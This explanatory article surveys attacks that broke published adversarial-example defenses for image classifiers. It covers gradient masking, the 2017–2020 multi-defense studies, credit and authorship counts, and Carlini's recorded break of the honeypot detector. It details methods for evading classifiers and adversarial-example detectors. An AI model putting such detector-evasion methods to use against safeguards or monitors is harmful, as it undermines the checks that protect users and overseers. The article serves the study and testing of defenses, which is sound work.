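# Credit, citation and labor in breaking published adversarial defenses

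## What it means to break a published defense

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine learning models fail when someone tries to make them fail. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likened them to optical illusions for machines. Researchers have known about the problem in neural networks for more than a decade, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) put the literature on it at over 3,000 papers.

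Many of those papers propose a defense, meaning a method that its authors claim will protect a model against a stated kind of attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states that other researchers quickly show most proposed defenses to be incorrect. Researchers call a defense broken when someone shows that it fails under the conditions its authors set, and they call the demonstration a break.

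### A classifier and a claim

A classifier for handwritten digits takes a small grey image, in which each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and returns one of ten labels. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) makes three altered versions of a 7 from MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. He brightens every pixel in the first, darkens every pixel in the second, and brightens some and darkens others in the third. All three still look like a 7 to a person. The changes in the third look like random speckle, but he chose their pattern carefully. A simple classifier labels that picture 0, which makes it an adversarial example.

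A published defense for this classifier needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. Without one, the defense makes no claim that anyone could test. Carlini and his co-authors (2019) divided the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the goal might be to produce any wrong label, and the capability might be to change each pixel by up to 0.3. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole design of the defense and all the model's parameters (the "white-box" setting). This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) offered a template for a complete claim: 90%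 accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

The threat model does not include a list of permitted attacks. Carlini's 2020 blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* stressed that defenders may set a narrow threat model but do not get to choose which attack is used against them. Nor is it useful for them to limit the attacker's computing time to a few thousand steps. Athalye and his co-authors argued that a defense is no more robust than another just because a successful attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

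The serious test of a defense is an adaptive attack, designed against that defense by someone who knows how it works. Off-the-shelf attacks are a weaker test because their inventors tuned them against earlier models, and a new defense may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Why the reported number is only a ceiling

The usual score for a defended model is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when each may change in the worst allowed way. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

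$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big].
$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The distance $d$ and the limit $\varepsilon$ come from the threat model; for the digits, $d$ is the largest change to any single pixel and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The minimum runs over every image within that limit, so a single adversarial example reduces the image's score to 0. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, which the field calls clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can be far lower. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used an ordinary classifier of small color photographs that had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

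In practice nobody can compute that minimum for a large network. Even for a network with one layer the exact problem is NP-hard, as Croce and colleagues note, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Evaluators therefore run an attack $a$, a search procedure that returns one candidate image $a(x_i)$ inside the allowed range, and they report

$$
\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(f,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}(f).
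$$

The inequality holds because the candidate is one of the images over which the minimum is taken. If the search finds an image that the model gets wrong, anyone with the model can confirm the error, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) notes that a stronger attack produces a lower figure and a tighter bound. Some researchers instead establish a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists near certain inputs, but Croce and colleagues caution that such bounds are often far below a model's actual robustness.

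An invented example shows how much the choice of attack matters. Our digit classifier, now defended, labels ten unmodified test images correctly. The first evaluator computes once, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the model's error, and moves every pixel by 0.3 in that direction. The model then mislabels images 1 to 4, so the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A second evaluator has read how the defense works. She takes many small steps, recomputes the direction after each one, restarts from several random points, and replaces the part of the defense that gave the first attack useless directions. She finds an adversarial example for all ten images and reports 0%. The model was the same in both tests, and the first evaluator had missed the adversarial examples that already existed for images 5 to 10.

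If the second attack had instead worked on images 5 to 10 and failed on 1 to 4, it would have given 40% on its own. The right figure would still be 0%, because all ten images would have a known adversarial example. A table listing 60% and 40% side by side would wrongly suggest that the model keeps at least 40% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image across all attacks before averaging. Under this method, an additional attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

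The numbers in the invented case are realistic. One defense that Athalye and colleagues examined altered each photograph before classifying it, for example by rebuilding it from small patches of clean photographs. Its authors had reported over 60% accuracy under attack for the best versions. The three attackers reproduced that result, then wrote an attack that took the alteration into account. Accuracy fell to 0% under adversarial changes of the same size.

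Sometimes one can work out the highest possible robust accuracy without searching for adversarial examples. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5, they can turn any MNIST image into the same uniform grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier given that square every time can only guess among ten labels, so no defense can have a robust accuracy above about 10% at that setting. Carlini made this argument because a paper accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, claimed more than 60%.

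### Gradient masking

The most familiar reason for an inflated score is gradient masking, in which a defense only hides the gradient that standard attacks follow. The gradient measures how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. If it is missing or misleading, attacks that rely on it fail and the model looks robust, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this obfuscated gradients when the design of the defense makes it unavoidable. They traced it to operations that have no usable gradient, to randomness, and to very long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses they studied, has the first problem. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. As the pixel value changes smoothly, the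 code changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. "Thermometer Encoding" reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone, on color photographs, against an attack built for it. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when running the model forward, substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and reduced the accuracy to 0%. Readers can look for warning signs in a defense paper's own tables: a one-step attack that does better than a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the gradient who does better than one who has it, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples where the gradient search found none.

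### How a break reaches the public

Breaks appear in several kinds of publication, and the kind affects how much credit researchers receive. A reviewed conference paper counts more toward an academic career than a row in somebody else's table.

The most visible breaks come from multi-defense studies, which test several published defenses and report which of them fail. Athalye and colleagues published theirs at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, tested thirteen defenses and appeared at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) covered methods that adjust the input or the model at the moment of use. For one of them, the reported robust accuracy of 51.02% fell to 3.7% under a better attack.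 Testing many defenses at once lets authors draw a general lesson, which reviewers can judge as research in its own right.

A paper that breaks a single defense is often a short preprint reporting one failure. Carlini wrote one about the 2024 defense, giving a technical explanation of what had gone wrong and describing the attack as so simple that it was "entirely uninteresting". The result is decisive for anyone thinking of using that defense, but it offers reviewers few new ideas.

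Other papers break defenses to demonstrate a new general attack method. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used an attack that needs no gradient. It nudges the image in random directions and compares the model's outputs. The attack reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, an existing defense that tries to clean an image before classification, from 75% to under 10%, and that of an existing denoising defense from 75% to 0%. The paper's main contribution is the attack and the theory behind it, and its title doesn't name the defenses that failed. AutoAttack, a later tool of the same general sort, is a fixed bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning but cannot adapt itself to an unfamiliar defense. Croce and colleagues report that it gives lower accuracy figures than the original papers for almost all the models they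 collected.

Some attack results appear in passing in papers on rival defenses, because researchers proposing a new defense attack earlier ones to get baselines. *PuriDefense* (2024) reports that the Square Attack, which uses only the model's answers to repeated queries, causes a large loss of robust accuracy in DISCO, an earlier defense that also purifies images. Such a result deserves some caution, since the researchers benefit if the older method looks weak. It is a break only if the claim made for DISCO covered that sort of attacker. It is also easy to overlook, since someone checking on DISCO has little reason to open a paper about a different defense.

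Finally, a researcher can write a blog post. Carlini's 2024 post shows the impossible figures and the single changed line of code that brings the defense down to 0%. He added to the post when the authors changed their method. Blog posts aren't peer reviewed, but that matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a reader with the code can run the attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to show only one way through a defense, whereas the defender has to show that there is none.

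### What a break refutes

An attack breaks a published defense only if it succeeds within the limits of the defense's claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust when the total change to an image, measured as a straight-line distance across all pixels, is at most 1.5. An attacker who instead limits the change to each pixel, and exceeds that total, has learned something useful about the defense but has not broken it.

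Within those limits, the same authors write that if a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced the figure to 80%, future papers should report 80% because the original result is wrong. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standard benchmark of robustness, follows this rule. Its leaderboard has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes lower figures from outside evaluations.

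A break can also be partial. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples) had a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

A broken method may still be useful under a narrower threat model. The denoising defense fell to 0% against an attacker with full access, but Uesato and colleagues still count it as progress against attackers who cannot see the model and do not know which defense is running. Similarly, the researchers who proposed the patch-rebuilding defense told Athalye and his co-authors that it might hold up better if the attacker lacked the exact details of the rebuilding. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the published one, and somebody would have to test it.

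## Who broke the defenses

Nicholas Carlini coauthored all three large multi-defense studies of image classifiers, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020. Nobody else coauthored more than two. In a June blog post, *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) wrote that he had coauthored more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than the rest of the community combined. He made the remark in passing while defending his work against a critic, and gave no count. Author lists are public, so others can count, but the result depends a good deal on what they count and whom they credit.

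### Ten detection methods, 2017

By 2017, methods that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly had a poor record, and several groups turned to detecting them instead, so that a system could refuse to answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed such detectors. Carlini was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Wagner was his adviser.

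Three of the methods train a second neural network to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Another three use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that breaks images into patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across a dataset. Two apply other statistical tests, and two rely on blurring or randomness.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. Six of the ten detection methods did much worse against this than their authors had believed. Carlini and Wagner then wrote attacks for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Against these, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, no method forced the attackers to make visible changes.

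These attacks took some design. Gong and colleagues had trained a detector that caught 98% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made on MNIST without regard to it. To fool the classifier and the detector together, the two attackers merged them into one artificial classifier with an extra label for "adversarial". Write $s_i$ for the original classifier's raw score for digit $i$, and $t$ for the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The merged classifier leaves the ten digit scores as they are and gives the extra label the score

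$$
s_{\text{adv}}=(1+t)\,\max_i s_i .
$$

Suppose the highest-scoring digit has a raw score of 8. If the detector returns 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". If the detector returns −0.5, the extra label scores 4 and the merged classifier outputs the digit. Any image that the merged classifier labels as the wrong digit has therefore evaded the detector and been misclassified by the digit classifier. The two researchers attacked the merged classifier with a method they already had, and it succeeded every time. The average change to an image, measured as a straight-line distance across all pixels, was 2.31, about 10% more than an undefended classifier required.

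They multiplied the two scores instead of adding a penalty for detection, because the search works badly when one part of its objective is far larger than another. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious objective often made a defense look much stronger than it was, so an evaluator who tried only that objective would have reported that the defense worked.

Other researchers soon relied on Carlini and Wagner's study. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) proposed a detector and compared it with the study's results for earlier ones. The paper also noted that Carlini and Wagner had re-implemented seven of the ten methods because nobody had released code for them.

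The ten methods were only some of the defenses that had been published. In a talk with the same title as the study, Carlini and Wagner showed a slide of fifteen other recent papers, most of them proposing defenses, and asked which of the defenses were robust. They broke two of them in a short paper the same year, MagNet and a method called "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks". A third paper on the slide, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, proposed a form of adversarial training that was included in the next large study.

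### Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined Carlini and Wagner for the 2018 study, and he and Carlini shared equal credit. According to their conference slides, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had thirteen defense papers. The three researchers tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The papers they left out included two with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers with no access to the model.

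The conference program fixed the rule, so the three researchers had little room to pick easy targets. Their study is therefore better evidence about defenses in general than a collection of one-off breaks, although it covers only one conference in one year.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. Six of those failed completely and one partially. One of the six, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes each image and pads its edges before classification. They had tested it against a few fixed resizing patterns and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over randomly chosen patterns, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

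Defense-GAN was the one defense that the three researchers only partly broke. It replaces each image with a close match that a generative network can produce. In theory, an attacker can defeat it with adversarial examples that the network itself can produce, and the researchers found such examples. In practice, that attack failed because the matching step is imperfect. A second attack worked on 45% of images.

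Two defenses held. The attackers could not disprove Madry and colleagues' claims for adversarial training. A related method by Na and colleagues kept 15% accuracy under a smaller limit on pixel changes, but they had claimed only about that much.

A strict reader could count five complete breaks instead of six by excluding the one against Ma and colleagues. They had proposed a measure for telling adversarial examples from ordinary images, and they told the attackers that they did not intend it as a defense. The attackers included it because the paper also argued that the resulting detector was hard to evade.

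### Thirteen defenses, 2020

The third study had a mostly new team. Florian Tramer (Stanford), Carlini (by then at Google) and Wieland Brendel (University of Tübingen) shared equal credit. Madry, whose defense had survived in 2018, was the fourth author.

They picked their thirteen defenses by hand. Each had to have passed review at a leading machine learning conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS) and to illustrate a distinct idea. If two papers looked likely to fail in the same way, the team took one. Breaking all thirteen therefore does not show how often published defenses fail. They do state that they reported on every defense they initially selected, which rules out the most obvious way of inflating the score, leaving out the defenses they could not break.

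Defenders became more careful after 2017. Tramer and colleagues estimated that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack that year, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet all thirteen defenses that the team attacked lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy.

One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Even a tiny change to the image then makes the network's scores jump, so the gradient at any single point is nearly useless. Its paper reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. The attackers averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

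"The Odds are Odd" proposed a defense that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift in a suspicious way. The paper claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples. The attackers noticed that existing attacks were detectable because they left the classifier's confidence in the wrong label either very low or unusually high. They altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector still caught 10% to 17% of these, depending on the version. When the attackers also accounted for the noise, it caught none.

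| Study | Authors | Affiliations | Defenses tested | Defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner | UC Berkeley | 10 detection methods from 7 papers | 10 (five added no robustness, three added a little, two helped only on simple datasets) |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner | MIT; UC Berkeley | 9 from ICLR 2018 | 7 (six fully, one partly) |
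| Tramer and colleagues, 2020 | Florian Tramer, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel, Aleksander Madry | Stanford; Google; University of Tübingen; MIT | 13 from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 13 |

Together the three teams tested 32 defenses and broke 30. Six people did the work, at five institutions.

### The other attackers

Brendel was breaking defenses before he worked with Carlini. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), he and Matthias Bethge examined a "biologically inspired" network by Nayebi and Ganguli that had seemed to resist attack. They argued that the attacks had failed because of limits in the computer's arithmetic, and the attacks worked once they stabilized the calculation.

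In 2018, Sharma and Chen used a stronger attack to break feature squeezing, a detection method that simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier changes its answer. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), credits them. Logan Engstrom and Marius Mosbach, each with colleagues, wrote separate papers on the failure of logit pairing, a training method that pushes a model to give similar scores to related images.

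Some of these people independently attacked the same defenses as Carlini's teams. Tramer and colleagues acknowledge that Hosseini and colleagues presented an attack on "The Odds are Odd" in 2019 that was very similar to theirs. At ICML in 2018, Jonathan Uesato, Brendan O'Donoghue, Aaron van den Oord and Pushmeet Kohli reported that their gradient-free search reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to under 10%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used an approximate gradient and got 9% at the same conference. Because the two teams got nearly the same result with different methods, it's hard to attribute the failure to a mistake by either.

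Later work came from a wider group of researchers. Carlini was not an author of the 2022 study of test-time defenses. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, to re-test published models in bulk.

The group was small, and Carlini's collaborators were not clearly separate from the rest. Brendel worked both with Carlini and separately from him. Engstrom and Athalye had written a paper together on robust adversarial examples before either published on logit pairing or the ICLR defenses.

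This list probably leaves out some attackers. Most of the names come from English-language surveys or from papers by people already on the list, so it will miss, for example, a team in China whose work those sources did not cite. robust-ml's community catalog, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, offered one remedy by letting anyone add to its list of defenses and the attacks that broke them. It still depended on someone knowing about a break and submitting it. Athalye and Carlini also advertised the catalog in their 2018 slides, so it may have reached people close to them first.

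### More than the rest combined?

Carlini's *List of Publications* makes it possible to count the defenses he broke. The tally below counts each published defense that a paper's abstract reports breaking, fully or in part. It covers adversarial examples for image classifiers and leaves out his attacks on privacy schemes, image-protection tools and detectors of synthetic pictures. The last row is the defense from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that he broke in his blog post.

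| Year | Target | Defenses broken | Number of authors | Carlini's equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Defensive distillation (two papers) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2017 | MagNet and "Efficient Defenses" | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2017 | Defenses built by combining weaker ones | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2017 | Detection methods | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 2018 | ICLR 2018 defenses | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2018 | CVPR 2018 defenses | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
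| 2020 | Thirteen conference defenses | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | Honeypots (first version) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | Detection methods | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | AI-Guardian | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | IEEE Security and Privacy defense | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| | Total | 44 | | 17.3 |

The total of 44 is approximate. The ten detection methods of 2017 came from seven papers, so counting papers instead would lower it to 41, and counting any defense that appears under two headings only once would lower it further. Carlini gave a rougher figure in his post on the 2024 defense, where he wrote that he had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones, and that he was not the only one breaking defenses.

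His statement looks right if every coauthor gets full credit for every defense. The other attackers named above broke at least seven defenses, at least two of which Carlini's teams also broke. To match his 44, the rest of the community would need about 37 more breaks by attackers not named here. Tramer's rough estimate of 40 publicly broken white-box defenses in 2020 also supports his statement, since the three large studies alone had broken 30.

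That comparison shouldn't carry too much weight. Carlini's smaller papers up to early 2020 bring his count to 37, which would leave three of Tramer's 40 for everyone else. Other people's breaks of Nayebi and Ganguli's network, feature squeezing and logit pairing would already account for those three. Tramer's figure was a round number given four years before Carlini made his claim, and he may have used different rules about what to include.

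The claim is weaker if one counts papers. Carlini said he had coauthored more "attacks", and an attack could reasonably mean a published work. By that reading he has twelve: eleven papers and the 2024 blog post. The other attackers named here have seven: Brendel and Bethge, Sharma and Chen, Engstrom and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues, and the test-time study. Five more papers by others would even the count. Attack results in papers on rival defenses, such as the one on DISCO, could easily supply those five.

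Automated re-tests could reverse the answer under either way of counting. If each lower robust accuracy that AutoAttack found for a model in RobustBench counts as a break, about 45 would put Croce and Hein ahead of Carlini without help from anyone else. A benchmark that takes in published models in bulk will eventually reach that number. These corrections arguably count as breaks because an inflated figure is wrong however it is exposed. But many of them may be small. A model whose robust accuracy falls from 56% to 55% still works about as well as claimed, while most of the defenses in the large studies lost nearly all of their claimed robustness.

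A reasonable compromise would be to count a re-test as a break only when most of the claimed robustness disappears. Carlini's statement might be true under that rule, but checking it would require comparing each defense's original figures with its AutoAttack figures, and he did not provide that comparison.

Dividing the credit changes the answer again. Let a paper $p$ break $d_p$ defenses and have $a_p$ authors, and give each author $d_p/a_p$ points. Carlini then receives

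$$
\sum_p \frac{d_p}{a_p}\approx 17.3
$$

of the 44 points, and his coauthors receive the other 26.7. Wagner has 8.8 of them, Athalye has 3.3, and Tramer, Brendel and Madry have about 3.3 each. On this basis Carlini is still well ahead of any other individual in the tally, but he has not done more than everyone else combined. Crediting only the first author gives a similar result. He comes first, or is the sole author, on papers that broke 16 of the defenses, while Tramer, Athalye, Oliver Bryniarski and Warren He come first on papers that broke the other 28.

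This doesn't contradict what he wrote, because he said "coauthored", but it matters for anyone who reads the statement as a description of how many people can do this work. Bryniarski's 2022 paper broke four detectors, and it lists Bryniarski, Nabeel Hingun, Pedro Pachuca and Vincent Wang ahead of Carlini. None of those four had appeared on the earlier break papers, and they learned to do what the 2017 team had done.

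The statement holds if one counts defenses, gives every coauthor full credit and leaves out automated re-tests. It probably fails if small corrections by software count, and certainly fails if coauthors share the credit. Under any of these counting methods, one person took part in a very large share of the breaks that researchers carried out by hand.

### What author lists leave out

An author list doesn't show who found the flaw in a defense. Tramer and colleagues mark three people as equal contributors but do not say which of them attacked which of the thirteen defenses. Equal contribution is a convention for sharing credit, and the actual division of work may have been quite different.

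Defense authors often helped, too, but are seldom counted. Athalye and colleagues thanked several people who had worked on the defenses they tested, including Xingjun Ma, Yang Song and Cihang Xie, for discussing them. Before submitting its paper, the 2020 team contacted the groups behind all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. One group never replied to the first message, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

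Carlini also describes notifying authors and checking for errors before going public. If a private warning leads someone to withdraw or repair a paper before publication, there may be no break paper, and nobody outside the exchange can credit the person who gave the warning. The same goes for a peer reviewer who describes a working attack in a confidential report. Carlini's dozen or so unpublished breaks would add considerably to his total, and nobody knows how many unpublished breaks other people have.

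The record also depends on which defenses attackers think are worth attacking. The 2018 and 2020 teams chose papers that major conferences had accepted. Carlini complained in 2020 that these conferences were accepting broken defenses at a worrying rate, and said that many defense preprints had obvious flaws and were never accepted anywhere. Someone may have quickly noticed those flaws without writing them up.

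Failed attacks are even harder to find. The 2018 paper is unusual in naming two defenses it could not break, and it could include them because it also had seven successes to report. A researcher who spends weeks on a single defense and fails to break it has little to publish, so her name will not appear beside that defense, even though her failure would be some of the best evidence in its favor.

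## How much work a break takes, and the disputes that follow

Few researchers record how long an attack takes them. Papers that break defenses usually describe the attack that worked and include little about the time spent getting code to run, checking results or writing to the defense's authors. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) is an exception. It shows his whole session keystroke by keystroke, from his first look at a defense's code to the final attack. Carlini posted it in September 2020 and added a commentary a few days later.

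### Two and a half hours with the honeypot defense

The defense was a detector from a group based mainly at the University of Chicago, described in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019). It relies on deliberately planted weaknesses called trapdoors, or honeypots. During training, the model's owner teaches a classifier to give a chosen wrong label whenever a small pattern appears in an image. An attacker searching for an adversarial example tends to find this trapdoor because it is easier to find than the model's natural weaknesses. The owner also records the trapdoor's signature, the typical response of the model's internal neurons to the planted pattern, and the detector flags any new image whose response is close to it. With a false alarm rate of 5% on ordinary images, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six standard attacks.

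Carlini measured his progress by the detector's AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of adversarial examples caught against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged, as the owner makes the detector more or less strict. If $s(x)$ is the suspicion score that the detector gives to image $x$, the area equals

$$
\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr\big[s(x_{\text{adversarial}})>s(x_{\text{ordinary}})\big]
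$$

for one adversarial example and one ordinary image, each picked at random. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Against earlier attacks, the honeypot detector had scored at least 0.97.

| Time (min:sec) | What Carlini did | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Introduced the defense and set up his code | |
| 26:28 | Began writing a standard attack | |
| 43:38 | Confirmed that the standard attack matched the paper's results | |
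| 59:02 | Began a stronger attack | |
| 72:17 | Confirmed the first break on a clean copy of the defense | 0.40 |
| 73:40 | Began redesigning the attack | |
| 116:15 | Confirmed that the new design worked much better | 0.25 |
| 124:54 | Adjusted settings and ran the attack for longer | |
| 141:55 | Finished | 0.017 |

Carlini spent the first 59 minutes building tools for running attacks and reproducing the paper's own result with the standard attack. If his figures had differed from the paper's, a low AUC later might only have meant that he was running the defense incorrectly. The first break took another 13 minutes and left the detector slightly worse than chance. He spent the remaining 70 minutes lowering its performance further, until it almost never worked.

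The first break used an ordinary method. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a search for the small change $\delta$ that maximizes

$$
\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x+\delta),\phi\big).
$$

The first term is the classifier's error. The second measures how closely the neurons' response $h$ matches the trapdoor's signature $\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to evading the detector. Carlini tried different values of $\lambda$, found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. The same formula had failed in Shan and colleagues' own tests. Carlini wrote that he could not explain the difference.

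A fixed weight can waste effort on a goal the image has already met. Carlini therefore made each step of the final attack depend on the image's current state. If the classifier already got the image wrong, the step changed the image only to evade the detector. Otherwise, it moved the image toward a wrong label, leaving out the part of the change that would have made the image easier to detect.

An AUC of 0.017 means that, given a random ordinary image and a random adversarial one, the detector scores the ordinary image as more suspicious about 98% of the time. Reversing the detector's decisions would not fix it, because an attacker could then aim for a score typical of ordinary images.

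The recording leaves out some of the work. According to Shan and colleagues, Carlini approached them after a conference had accepted their paper and offered to test the defense. They gave him early access to the code and discussed the design with him. His break paper also covers an attacker who does not know the trapdoor's signature and has to estimate it from adversarial examples. The stages he listed for the recording don't include that attack. In their acknowledgments, Shan and colleagues thanked him for "significant time and effort", which suggests that the exchange took more than one afternoon.

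Shan and colleagues also amended the defense before publication. The new version compared only a random subset of neurons, which the owner could keep changing, and could use several trapdoors for each label. On handwritten digits, comparing 5% of the neurons cut the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks from nearly 90% to 40%. They called these results preliminary and acknowledged that his attacks had broken the basic version. Carlini did not test the amended version in his 2020 paper.

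Carlini returned to the honeypot idea a year later in a five-author paper led by Bryniarski. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes attacks on four detectors, including a honeypot detector that ignores a random sample of neurons. The attackers had to convert the defended model from one programming framework to another, which could have introduced errors. They sent their results to the defense's authors, who confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded the detector.

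### An estimate of the hours per break

In his honeypot paper, Carlini called two and a half hours "not an atypical amount of time" and said that each attack in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses took about as long. At that rate, breaking all thirteen would have taken 32.5 hours, less than one working week.

Yet when that study came out, Carlini wrote that he and his three coauthors had spent the last two months on it. If all four had worked on nothing else, that would be eight person-months, or

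$$
\frac{4\times 2}{13}\approx 0.62
$$

person-months for each defense. With 160 working hours in a month, this comes to about 98 hours per defense, roughly forty times the length of the recording.

The 98 hours are an upper limit, since four researchers with other duties probably did not spend two whole months on one project. But even if each spent only a quarter of their time on it, they would have put in 320 hours, and the attack sessions would account for about a tenth of that. The rest would have gone to choosing and reading the papers, getting the code to run, checking the results, contacting thirteen groups of authors and writing a long paper.

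An expert probably needs a few hours to find and carry out an attack when working code is available, and perhaps a few working days to produce a break that is ready to publish. This estimate is based on one recorded session and one man's recollection of the others. It also assumes that the defense's authors reply to emails and that everyone agrees on what the defense is.

### Sabre and the grey square

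Neither assumption held for Sabre, the defense from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy whose impossible accuracy figure came up earlier. Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed filtering adversarial noise out of an input and reconstructing the input before classifying it. They claimed over 60% robust accuracy on MNIST digits when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5.

By Carlini's argument, no defense can reach that figure, because an attacker with this limit can replace every test image with the same grey square $g$. Suppose the classifier labels the square as the digit $k$. It is then right only for the images that really showed a $k$, and

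$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(g)=y_i\big]=\frac{n_k}{n}\approx 10\%,
$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test images of that digit. MNIST has 10,000 test images, about 1,000 for each digit. A robust accuracy of 60% would mean that 6,000 of them survive every permitted change, but at most about 1,000 can survive the grey square. The evaluation must have missed adversarial examples for some 5,000 images. Adding randomness to the defense doesn't help, because a classifier that guesses a different digit each time is still right only about one time in ten.

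The argument fails at the more common limit of 0.3, where a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the attacker cannot make them the same shade.

The paper reported a second impossible result, in which the defended model had 83% accuracy on unmodified images and 94% under attack. An attacker is always allowed to leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack can never exceed accuracy on unmodified images. Diallo and Patras replied that their defense had improved accuracy by removing noise from the inputs. Carlini answered that an attack that returned the image unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks they had used.

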